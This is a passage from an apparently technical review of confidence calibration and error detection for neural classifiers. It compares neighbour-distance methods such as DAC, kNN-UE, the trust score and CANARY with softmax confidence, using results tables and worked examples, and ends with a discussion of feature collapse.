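where s_l is the k-th neighbour distance at layer l, measured between representations of length one. The softmax then uses the class scores divided by S(x). Inputs far from the training data get a larger S, which brings the class probabilities closer together. The predicted class stays the same because every class score is divided by the same positive number.

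In an example with two layers, the class scores are 4, 2 and 0, and the weights are w_0 = 0.5, w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = 1. If the distances are 0.4 and 0.3, S is 1.0 and the confidence stays at 0.87. If both distances are 1.0, S is 2.0 and the confidence falls to 0.67.

An optimiser fits the weights by minimising the squared difference between the resulting probabilities and the true answers on held-out familiar data, counting the true class as 1 and every other class as 0. Tomani and colleagues allow only positive weights, because a negative one would make the network more confident about outliers. The rescaled scores can then go through another calibration method, such as ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes.

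The tests used uncorrupted test images and versions with 18 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error in percent, averaged over the uncorrupted images and all corruptions and severities.

| Data set and network | Softmax | Temperature scaling | The same with DAC | Ensemble scaling | The same with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
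| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Most of the improvement over the plain softmax usually comes from ordinary calibration. Adding DAC removes anywhere from almost none of the remaining error, on Xception, to nearly half of it, on VGG16. Across 12 networks and five calibration methods, DAC lowered the average error in 59 of 60 cases. In the other case, a CIFAR-100 network, the error rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. The vision transformer was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling made its calibration slightly worse.

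DAC helped mainly on corrupted images. When Tomani and colleagues added it to a method that already computes a temperature for each input from its class scores, the error on uncorrupted images changed by −0.4 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the network. On the most severely corrupted images, the error fell by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Neighbour distances therefore add information about corruption that the class scores lack.

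Distances in the hidden layers were more useful than distances between vectors of class scores, and DAC never gave the latter much weight. Using every layer was not reliably better than using a selection of layers spread through the network, probably because each extra layer adds a weight to fit.

### Adding the neighbours' labels

DAC ignores labels, so it does not lower the confidence of an input that lies close to many examples of other classes. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, add label agreement. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies every class score z_i by a weight W:

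p(y_i | x) = exp(W·z_i) / Σ_j exp(W·z_j)

W = (α/K)·Σ_k exp(−d_k/τ) + λ·(S/K + b)

Here K is the number of neighbours, d_k is the distance to the k-th one, and S is now the number of neighbours that carry the predicted label. The first term shrinks as the neighbours get farther away, and the second grows with S. An optimiser fits α, τ, λ and b on held-out data. The first three must be positive, but b may be negative, which could make W negative and reverse the order of the classes. The claim that the method preserves accuracy therefore depends on W staying positive.

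In an example from the paper, a network classifies the review "This movie is not bad" with class scores of 2.5 and 0.3, which give a softmax confidence of 0.90. The three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and all have the other label. With α = 0.5, τ = 1, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the distance term is 0.36 and the label term is 0.05. Their sum W is 0.41, which lowers the confidence to 0.71. The same formula applies to all four combinations of near or far neighbours and matching or differing labels, if "far" means adding 5 to each distance.

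| | All three neighbours agree | None agrees |
|---|---|---|
| near | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| far | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Both signals lower the confidence, but the formula adds them, so one can partly compensate for the other. With these parameters, an input whose neighbours all agree still gets a confidence of about 0.77, no matter how far it is from them.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on DeBERTa-family language models, using the final hidden layer and 32 neighbours. The tasks were to judge whether a review is positive, decide how two sentences relate logically, and find names of people, places and organisations in text. For each task, they fitted the method on data from one source and tested it on data from that source and others. The table gives calibration errors from the paper's February 2025 revision, in percent, averaged over five runs.

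| Test data | Softmax | Temperature scaling | DAC | Distance only | Distance and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews (familiar) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| restaurant reviews | 4.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| sentence pairs (familiar) | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| sentence pairs, other source | 9.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| names, broadcast news (familiar) | 7.8 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
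| names, newswire | 17.1 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| names, telephone calls | 21.2 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 14.2 |

Distance accounts for most of the improvement over the softmax. Adding labels lowered the error further in six of the seven rows, though some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On restaurant reviews, the labels lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.82 to 0.72, but that of correct predictions only from 0.95 to 0.93.

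In the name-finding task, using the neighbours' labels improved calibration but made the confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. The task has 37 labels, and most words are labelled "not a name". Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that a correctly recognised name may have many neighbours with other labels, which lowers its confidence too much.

### What the search costs

Searching one layer once per input adds little time. On 4,908 sentence pairs, with a reference set of about 393,000, the plain softmax took 8.4 seconds and kNN-UE took 9.1. Name-finding needs a search for every word, and kNN-UE doubled the time on the broadcast-news test set from 2.5 to 5.0 seconds. DAC took 785 seconds on the sentence pairs because Hashimoto and colleagues searched every layer of the model.

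DAC does not have to be that slow. In an ImageNet test by Tomani and colleagues, it took 37 milliseconds per image, compared with 34 for ensemble scaling. They searched only six layers, and their chosen settings for ImageNet store 1% of the training images. Fitting DAC took about 14 minutes, including the time to run the training images through the network.

Approximate search reduces time and storage. Product quantisation splits each stored vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry from a small list of typical pieces. On the broadcast news data, this shrank the reference set from 636 to 10 megabytes and cut the time from 5.0 to 3.3 seconds, while the calibration error rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. But it found only 21% of the neighbours that an exact search returns.

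Searching only the most promising clusters of vectors and reducing the number of dimensions cut the time to 2.9 seconds. The search then found only 0.02% of the true neighbours, but the calibration error was still only 2.1%, compared with 5.3% for temperature scaling. Calibration seems to depend less on finding the exact neighbours than on finding stored examples with similar distances and labels. A user who wants to inspect the neighbours as an explanation would still need the exact ones. On newswire, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin grew from 17 to 24 points.

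### When the hidden layers are not available

Companies often sell access to a language model without revealing its activations, so users cannot search its hidden layers. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, search for similar questions instead. They start with questions the model has already answered, each labelled by whether its answer was correct. An embedding function, separate from the model's hidden layers, turns the text of each question into a vector. For a new question, they find the 20 stored questions with the highest cosine similarity and record each one's similarity and label.

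A small classifier, a logistic regression or random forest, combines this record with existing uncertainty scores to predict whether the new answer is correct. One such score is the estimate the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Others measure how much the meaning varies across 20 other answers to the same question.

The neighbours in this space show whether the model usually does well on questions with similar wording or subject matter, but not how it processed this particular question. Two different answers to the same question get the same neighbour information, and questions about the capitals of France and Burkina Faso may be close together even if one is much harder for the model. The stored labels here record the model's past success, whereas a hidden-layer search stores class labels and compares inputs using the classifier's own representations.

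The tests used three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four sets of questions. Adding only neighbour information to the model's own estimate raised the AUROC for detecting errors in 11 of the 12 cases, and the average gain over all 12 was about 0.015. The classifier had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling applied to the model's estimate in five cases and a higher one in seven.

The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the largest model, the calibration error was 32.5% for its own estimate, 18.3% after temperature scaling and 8.8% with the classifier. Part of this gain may not come from the neighbours. For a yes-or-no probability, temperature scaling can move the value towards or away from one half but never across it, so it cannot correct a model that gives a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right 40% of the time. Logistic regression can, because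 it also has a constant term. Mbacke and colleagues did not test a correction with this constant but without neighbour signals.

Adding scores from 20 further answers reduced the error on SimpleQA to 4.0%, and the AUROC was higher in every case than with neighbours and the model's estimate alone. These scores require many more calls to the model. The paper does not report results for the full version without the neighbours, so their contribution to it is unknown.

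### When the new data differ

A fitted map is correct only while predictions with a given score are right as often as they were in the held-out data. In the first table of this section, predictions with four agreeing neighbours are right 96% of the time. The map still gives the right confidence for them if harder inputs become more common but this share stays at 96%. If a blurred lens lowers the share to 80%, however, the map still returns 0.96. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes calibration as often fragile under such changes, and lists density-based methods among the remedies that tend to need extra computation or assumptions.

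Distance can help if blurring also moves images away from the stored examples. But the optimiser fits the weights on familiar data, where large distances are rare, so the formula has to extrapolate for inputs much farther away. Tomani and colleagues found that a larger held-out set of familiar data improved DAC's calibration on ordinary images but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones, which they attribute to overfitting to the familiar data.

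In name-finding, kNN-UE had a calibration error of 1.8% on the familiar test data, broadcast news, but 14.2% on telephone calls. That was still better than the plain softmax's 21.2%, but testing only on broadcast news would have understated the error on calls by a factor of about eight. Reviews were easier, with errors of 1.0% for films and 1.5% for restaurants.

The formula also limits how well each method handles very distant inputs. Distances between vectors of length one never exceed 2, so DAC's S cannot exceed w_0 plus twice the sum of the layer weights. Like a constant temperature, S therefore only delays the rise of a ReLU network's confidence towards 1 as the class scores grow. The distance-only version of kNN-UE does better if the distances grow with the class scores, because its weight W then shrinks exponentially. Adding the label term brings the problem back when the neighbours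 agree, because W no longer approaches zero.

Every prediction for an image from an unseen class is wrong, so confidence should be as low as possible. Tomani and colleagues mixed ImageNet test images with photographs of 200 other kinds of object. Adding DAC to temperature scaling raised the AUROC for separating the two groups from 0.849 to 0.855 on DenseNet169 and from 0.785 to 0.828 on BiT-M. The improvement on DenseNet169 is small, although DAC had clearly improved that network's calibration on corrupted images.

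Two methods from 2026 adjust the temperature without using neighbours. *Query2Uncertainty* uses a learned density model for 3D object detection and limits the density signal so that outliers don't cause excessive corrections. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* uses softmax confidence alone. It sets the temperature to a·(1 − q) + b, where q is the quantile of the input's confidence and a and b are positive. This needs no reference set, but an unfamiliar input with very high softmax confidence gets nearly the lowest temperature, so the method cannot correct the overconfidence that distance is meant to detect.

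Most evidence for DAC comes from artificial corruptions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that a later calibration method did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images when combined with DAC, but calls for more tests on changes that occur in practice. Until such tests exist for a given use, a small labelled sample from the new source is the most direct way to check calibration. If 200 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and only 160 are correct, the gap is more than three standard errors, enough to show that the old calibration map no longer fits.

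## Do neighbour distances find errors that the softmax misses?

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, stored a network's penultimate-layer representations of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and looked up the nearest neighbours of each validation image. On average, misclassified images lay farther from their neighbours than correctly classified ones, and fewer of their neighbours had the predicted label. However, a large distance does not necessarily mean that an image is misclassified.

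A difference in averages can still be unreliable for judging single predictions, so they also measured the AUROC for error detection. The two simple neighbour scores in the table use 200 neighbours.

| Score | ImageNet | Second validation set | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| average neighbour distance | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.826 |
| label agreement | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
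| learned combination | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.862 |

Both neighbour scores did worse than the softmax, and distance did worse than label agreement. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that most test images are close to the training data, so errors arise mainly where the network cannot tell classes apart. On corrupted images, which are less like the training data, distance did almost as well.

The learned combination is a small neural network that takes as input the softmax confidence and, for each of ten neighbours, the neighbour's representation and whether its label matches the prediction. It beat the softmax by 0.018 on ImageNet, or by 0.014 after the softmax was recalibrated. Some of this gain may not come from distances or labels. The neighbours' representations indicate roughly what kind of image the input is, so the combination could learn that the classifier often fails on certain kinds.

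### Why the two signals overlap

The softmax and the neighbours both depend on the penultimate representation, so if the earlier layers map an image into the wrong class's region, both tend to favour that class.

Suppose a representation has three entries. The final layer uses the first as the score of class A and the second as the score of class B, and it ignores the third. The training examples of A lie close to (4, 0, 0) and those of B close to (0, 4, 0). The network predicts A for each of these inputs:

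| Input | Representation | Softmax confidence | Nearest examples | Distance to centre of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary A | (4, 0, 0) | 0.98 | all A | 0 |
| B mistaken for A | (3.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.95 | all A | 0.7 |
| borderline | (2.1, 1.9, 0) | 0.55 | A and B | 2.7 |
| unusual | (4, 0, 3) | 0.98 | all A | 3.0 |

Both signals miss the B mistaken for A, and both flag the borderline input. They differ only on the unusual input, which has a large distance but the same softmax confidence as an ordinary A. Neighbour distances can therefore find additional errors mainly among unusual inputs, and only if the network gets these wrong more often than its confidence suggests.

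This overlap also means that a score can detect errors well on its own and still add nothing to the softmax. Consider 1,000 predictions, grouped by both signals:

| Softmax confidence | Neighbours | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | close | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| high | distant | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| low | close | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| low | distant | 80 | 32 | 40% |

Among inputs with the same softmax confidence, neighbour distance makes no difference to the error rate. When softmax confidence is ignored, the error rate is 2.9% among the 820 inputs with close neighbours and 18.9% among the 180 with distant ones. Studies need to test whether adding the neighbour score to the softmax improves the confidence ranking, but many only compare the two with each other.

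### Neighbour scores as rivals to the softmax

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) compared the trust score with softmax confidence and with their own method, ConfidNet. They followed the network designs that Jiang and colleagues had used and added a very small network for MNIST. The table gives the AUROC for error detection.

| Data set and network | Softmax | Trust score | ConfidNet |
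|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

The trust score beat the softmax only for the simplest network. This agrees with the weak image results of Jiang and colleagues, and Corbière and colleagues likewise suspect that distances are less useful in high dimensions. Corbière and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel in street scenes, where the trust score reached 0.683 and the softmax 0.844. That comparison is less informative, because the search required so much computation that they kept only a small random share of the training pixels as neighbours.

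ConfidNet provides indirect evidence about what the penultimate layer contains. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The version in the table also adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, but a version that left those layers unchanged still beat the softmax, by 72.7% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100 and by 43.9% to 35.1% on MNIST. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which reflect how many of the flagged predictions are really wrong. So the penultimate layer holds some information about errors that softmax confidence lacks, although only a little on CIFAR-100.

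Jaeger and colleagues covered far more sources of error. They used six image data sets and tested networks on ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method beat the softmax across this range. They did not test a neighbour score. The most similar method they tested was the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, which did worse than the softmax in all 12 settings without new classes. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, for example, its AURC was 83.4, against 69.0 for the softmax. This is only indirect evidence about neighbours, because the Mahalanobis distance relies on class averages, which can hide structure that individual examples preserve.

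*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* reports an AUROC of 0.875 on CIFAR-10 for its learned combination of class probabilities and similarities to neighbours in every class, compared with 0.870 for the trust score and 0.837 for the softmax. On the same data set, Corbière and colleagues had found that the softmax did better than the trust score, with 0.915 against 0.885. Most of the difference between the two studies is in the softmax results, since the trust score did about equally well in both. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether neighbours improve on the softmax depends heavily on how good the softmax is.

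The results on tabular data point the same way. The table gives the AUROC for two of the three classifiers.

| Data set | Classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter recognition | logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| letter recognition | neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| satellite images | logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
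| satellite images | neural network | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| credit-card default | logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| credit-card default | neural network | 0.690 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

Neighbour distances helped most when logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries between classes, was used to classify letters. For credit-card default, the trust score was clearly worse than the classifier's own confidence, and combining the two was little better than using the classifier's confidence alone.

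Two features of this study favour neighbours. For tabular data, the search uses the raw inputs instead of a hidden layer, so the classifier's mistakes do not affect which neighbours it finds. The model that combines neighbours with class probabilities also learns from labelled validation data to predict the class afresh, so it is partly a second, perhaps better, classifier. A control experiment on seven tabular data sets addresses this second point. The same kind of model did worse with only the class probabilities or only the neighbours than with both, so the neighbours added something the model could not learn from the probabilities alone.

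### What remains after combination with the softmax

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, directly tested which part of the neighbour information still helps once the softmax is available. They ran a factorial experiment, which varies several design choices independently so that the effect of each can be measured. The choices were:

- which part of the representation to use
- how to measure distance
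- whether to compare an input with all training images or only with those of the predicted class

When the distance was used alone on a vision transformer, the choice of comparison group affected the AUROC most. Comparing each input only with examples from its predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 points (a point is 0.01). The choice of representation changed it by 2.1 points, and the choice of distance measure changed it by 1.5.

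When the distances were combined with the softmax, the 5.6-point advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network, the same pattern as in the table of 1,000 predictions. Distance to the predicted class mostly reflects how clearly an input belongs to that class, which the softmax already measures. The remaining advantage still helped somewhat on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Adding the distance to the predicted class improved on the softmax for every network, while adding the distance to all classes made the score worse than the softmax alone on the vision transformer.

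Shin and Kim also give a geometric reason to expect the softmax to miss information. At any given input, softmax confidence rises fastest in one direction of the representation, and very small steps at right angles to that direction leave it unchanged. A representation with 768 entries has 767 independent directions of this second kind. But the same is true of any smooth score that reduces 768 entries to one number, including a neighbour distance. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument shows only that the softmax could miss something, and experiments are needed to show whether it matters.

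### How CANARY works

Their method, CANARY, leaves the classifier unchanged and stores only correctly classified training images. It then works as follows:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the stored representations vary most (their main principal components).
2. Remove those directions from each representation, which leaves a residual.
3. Measure the distance from the new input's residual to the 100th-nearest stored residual of the predicted class.
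4. Compare this distance and the softmax confidence with the values for correctly classified validation images.
5. Combine the two results with a weight w.

If φ(x) is the representation, μ the average stored representation and V the matrix whose columns are the 512 directions, the residual is

r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)

In the three-entry example, the average is (2, 2, 0) if the classes are equally large, and the main direction runs from A to B. Subtracting the average and removing that direction leaves (0, 0, 3) for the unusual input, the only one on which distance and softmax disagree, and (0, 0, 0) for the other three.

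Step 4 puts both signals on the same scale. Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger residual distance than the input, and s_m the share whose softmax confidence is no higher than the input's. The final score is

S(x) = w·ln s_m + (1 − w)·ln s_r

The weight w determines how far an unusual residual can override the softmax. Suppose one input has s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.5, and another has s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02. With w = 0.95, their scores are −0.69 and −0.68, so the second still ranks slightly higher despite its very unusual residual. With w = 0.70, the second input's score falls to −1.53, far below the first's, which stays at −0.69.

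Shin and Kim tuned only the weight w for each network, using ordinary ImageNet validation images. They repeatedly chose the w with the best AUROC on one half of the images and checked it on the other half. They always used 100 neighbours and set the number of removed directions by a fixed rule. However, they justify comparing with the predicted class partly by the results on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A is not a fully independent test of the finished method.

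### How much CANARY adds

The main test runs five ImageNet networks on 77 kinds of shifted data, for 385 settings in total. The shifted data are 15 corruptions at five severities each, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which shows the classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The main measure is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible for a classifier of that accuracy. On this measure, CANARY matched or improved on the softmax in 382 settings. By AUROC it did so in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

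The table gives AUROC values. The first column is for ordinary validation images, and the last four are averages over the 77 kinds of shifted data. For ResNet-50 and Swin-B, the trust score's average is calculated from the separate results for each group of corruptions.

| Network | Softmax, ordinary images | Weight w | Softmax | Trust score | CANARY | Gain over softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
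| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.826 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.784 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.836 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.827 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.807 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

These gains are consistent but small. In 1,000 random pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction on EfficientNet-B4, the softmax gives the correct prediction higher confidence in about 832 pairs, and CANARY does so in about 841. On ViT-B/16, the improvement is less than one pair in 1,000. Averaged over all coverages, the error rate among accepted predictions falls by 0.95 percentage points on EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.04 percentage points on ViT-B/16.

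The count of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 375 of the settings use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet validation images and so are far from independent tests. Also, where the tuned weight is 0.95, CANARY can't do much worse than the softmax because the two scores are nearly the same. That is a sensible property for a deployed system, but it is little help in judging how much information the distances contain.

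The gains were larger on natural changes. On ImageNet-R, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.028 for EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.019 for Swin-B, but only by 0.002 for ViT-B/16. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that Shin and Kim held out for testing, the gains for the same three networks were 0.017, 0.015 and zero.

Even so, neighbour distances may not be the best way to find errors that the softmax misses on such images. fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, beat CANARY on ImageNet-R for all five networks without using the softmax. For ConvNeXt-B, fDBD scored 0.868, compared with 0.852 for CANARY and 0.837 for the softmax. Over all 77 kinds of shifted data, though, fDBD was worse than the softmax on that network.

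### Larger gains where the softmax is weaker

In the table, the gain rises steadily as the softmax's AUROC on ordinary images falls. Shin and Kim call this the "headroom law" and propose using it to forecast, before deployment, how much CANARY will help. To check that the architecture was not the cause, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The gain on shifted data was 0.0008 for the version whose softmax had an AUROC of 0.8783, and 0.0042 for the version whose softmax had an AUROC of 0.8651. The version with the weaker softmax was also slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), so low accuracy does not explain its larger gain.

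A single pair cannot show that the quality of the softmax is the cause, because the final training also changes the representation and hence the distances. The pattern is also best treated as a rough forecast, since ViT-L/16, a larger transformer, gained 0.0010, slightly more than ViT-B/16, even though it had the best softmax of all the ImageNet networks, at 0.8837. The pattern does agree with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the trust score's lead shrank as training made a network more accurate.

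### Is the residual needed?

Shin and Kim attribute CANARY's benefit to removing the main directions, which they say contain the class information that the softmax already uses. Their control experiment weakens this explanation. When they varied the number of removed directions from zero to 90% of the total, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where CANARY gained 0.0079, the AUROC differed by less than 0.001 between removing no directions and removing up to 512. With none removed, the method uses an ordinary distance to neighbours of the predicted class.

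They reply that the combination discards the redundant information anyway, so leaving it in does no harm. That may be right, but then the projection mainly saves storage. The comparison with one class and the careful weighting against the softmax seem to matter more.

Part of the signal may also reflect which classes are difficult. Shin and Kim found that classes with widely scattered residuals had higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64 across six networks. An input that the network assigns to a scattered class tends to get a large distance even if it is typical of that class, because CANARY compares its distance with those of all classes together. The score can therefore rank predictions of difficult classes lower even when the input is not unusual. Comparing CANARY with a score that combines softmax confidence and each class's past error rate would show how much class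 difficulty contributes.

The low scores reported for the plain k-th neighbour distance are weak evidence against it. For ConvNeXt-B, Shin and Kim give an average AUROC of 0.525 in their summary, but their separate results for the same settings average 0.726. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the plain distance scored 0.299 and 0.264 for two networks, so correct predictions usually lay farther from the training data than errors did. Differences in the length of the representations could cause this, as they did for unfamiliar images when Sun and colleagues did not scale the representations to unit length.

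### When adding distance makes the ranking worse

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found that using a distance could do harm. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image's representation lay from the average for its predicted class, after dividing every entry by its standard deviation. He then combined this distance with softmax confidence and entropy in a logistic regression. Because he measured distances to class centroids, the study does not test nearest neighbours.

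| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| softmax entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| distance to class centroid | 0.822 | 48 |
| confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Misclassified images were farther from the centroid on average than correctly classified ones (0.71 against 0.56), as on ImageNet, but adding distance lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, so random variation in the choice of test images does not explain it. However, the experiment used only one training run and no shifted or corrupted data.

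The loss also reduced the share of images that could be accepted under a limit on errors. Gogulapati chose thresholds that guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among accepted predictions for new images from the same source. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images and the threshold on the three-signal combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, the entropy threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal combination met the guarantee.

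Gogulapati offered three explanations but tested none. The first is that distance repeats what the softmax measures. This overlap alone cannot explain a worse ranking, because a combined score could give distance no weight and keep the original order.

His second explanation, the way logistic regression combines the signals, is more convincing. Logistic regression is fitted to give accurate error probabilities overall, whereas the AUROC depends on the order of the predictions. Confidence averaged 0.981 on the images used for fitting, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Two predictions with confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 therefore differ by only about 0.01 standard deviations, although their order may matter. A typical difference in distance is around a hundred times larger on this scale and can easily reverse that order. This would explain why the combination did worse than entropy among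 the most trusted predictions but almost as well at 90% coverage, where it accepted 286 errors and entropy accepted 281.

The third explanation is that distance to a centroid is a weak signal and a neighbour distance might have done better. This may be part of the reason, but a stronger distance could still disrupt the ranking of confident predictions if the regression used it in the same way.

### What would reconcile the results

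CANARY avoids this problem by converting both signals to ranks among validation images, which spreads out confidences close to 1, and by picking the weight that gives the best order. Combining Gogulapati's distance with the softmax in this way should give a result close to the softmax alone, perhaps slightly better. Nobody has yet reported that experiment, but it would take little compute, since it needs no new training.

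The number of errors that the softmax misses also varies between datasets. In Gogulapati's experiment, only 8 of the 708 errors were among the more confident half of the predictions, so a second score could catch very few errors in that half. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, most errors resemble the borderline input in the three-entry example, and the softmax already ranks those low. Natural changes such as those in ImageNet-R can produce more inputs that look unusual but still get high confidence, and distance can help with those.

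Neighbours should also add more information when the search uses a representation that was not learned from the same class labels. Shin and Kim's results for DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns its representation from unlabelled images, are a small test of this. The trust score alone averages 0.854 over the 77 kinds of shifted data, the same as CANARY and slightly above the softmax's 0.852. On the five main networks, which were trained with labels, the trust score's average was always below the softmax's. A difference of 0.002 on one network is weak evidence, but Mandelbaum and Weinshall found a larger effect when they took neighbours from a second, separately trained network.

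A stricter test would compare two combinations that use the same classifier and the same labelled validation images. One would use only the softmax outputs and each class's past error rate, and the other would add the neighbour distance. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would show whether a gain of 0.001 is real. Counting the errors each combination finds among predictions with confidence above, say, 0.99 would directly measure what the softmax misses.

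## Why can an unfamiliar input land close to training examples?

Scores based on hidden-layer distances can use only the information that the hidden layers keep. In the three-entry example of the previous section, the final layer did not use the third entry, but the representation still contained it, so the unusual input had a large distance. If an earlier layer had dropped that entry, the unusual input would have had the same representation as an ordinary one. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues gave the name feature collapse to this effect, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation.

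### One coordinate kept out of two

Their example has inputs with two coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, apart from a few random errors, and the second coordinate is irrelevant to it. The best possible classifier therefore looks only at the first. Suppose that its hidden layer passes on the first coordinate and drops the second, and that the reference set contains these five examples:

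| Stored input | Class | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | positive | 0.9 |
| (1.0, −0.7) | positive | 1.0 |
| (1.2, 0.1) | positive | 1.2 |
| (−0.8, −0.2) | negative | −0.8 |
| (−1.1, 0.5) | negative | −1.1 |

A new input (1, 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean in the second coordinate and more than 999 away from every stored input. Yet its representation is 1.0, the same as the second example's. With k = 3, the k-th neighbour distance is 0.2 and label agreement is 1. The trust score is infinite because the distance to the predicted class is zero. An ordinary input (1, 0) has the same representation, so these three measures, and any other formula applied to the representation, give the same values for both inputs.

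Whether the network should have kept the second coordinate depends on what that coordinate measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that a wildly abnormal medical reading deserves attention even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis, whereas the temperature on a distant planet does not. The training data could be identical in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether the network should keep the coordinate.

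### What training for classification keeps

Training adjusts the weights to lower the classification loss, which depends on the input only through the class scores. A network therefore has the same loss whether it keeps the second coordinate in an unused entry or drops it, though the usual penalty on large weights slightly favours dropping it. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the difference either, as *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out for networks that separate two crescent-shaped classes equally well.

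Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. They divide an input into class features, which separate the classes from one another, and domain features, which all training examples share. In a set of chest X-rays, the signs of each disease are class features, and whatever makes an image an X-ray is a domain feature. They assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y)

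where x is the input, z the representation and y the label. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises storing information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. If the domain features are independent of the class features, storing them raises the first term and does nothing for the second. The best representation therefore contains no information about the domain.

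Yang and colleagues' proof that this loss is inevitable covers only their idealised objective. Ordinary training does not explicitly minimise I(x; z), and they acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real network discards.

### A network that has never seen a dog

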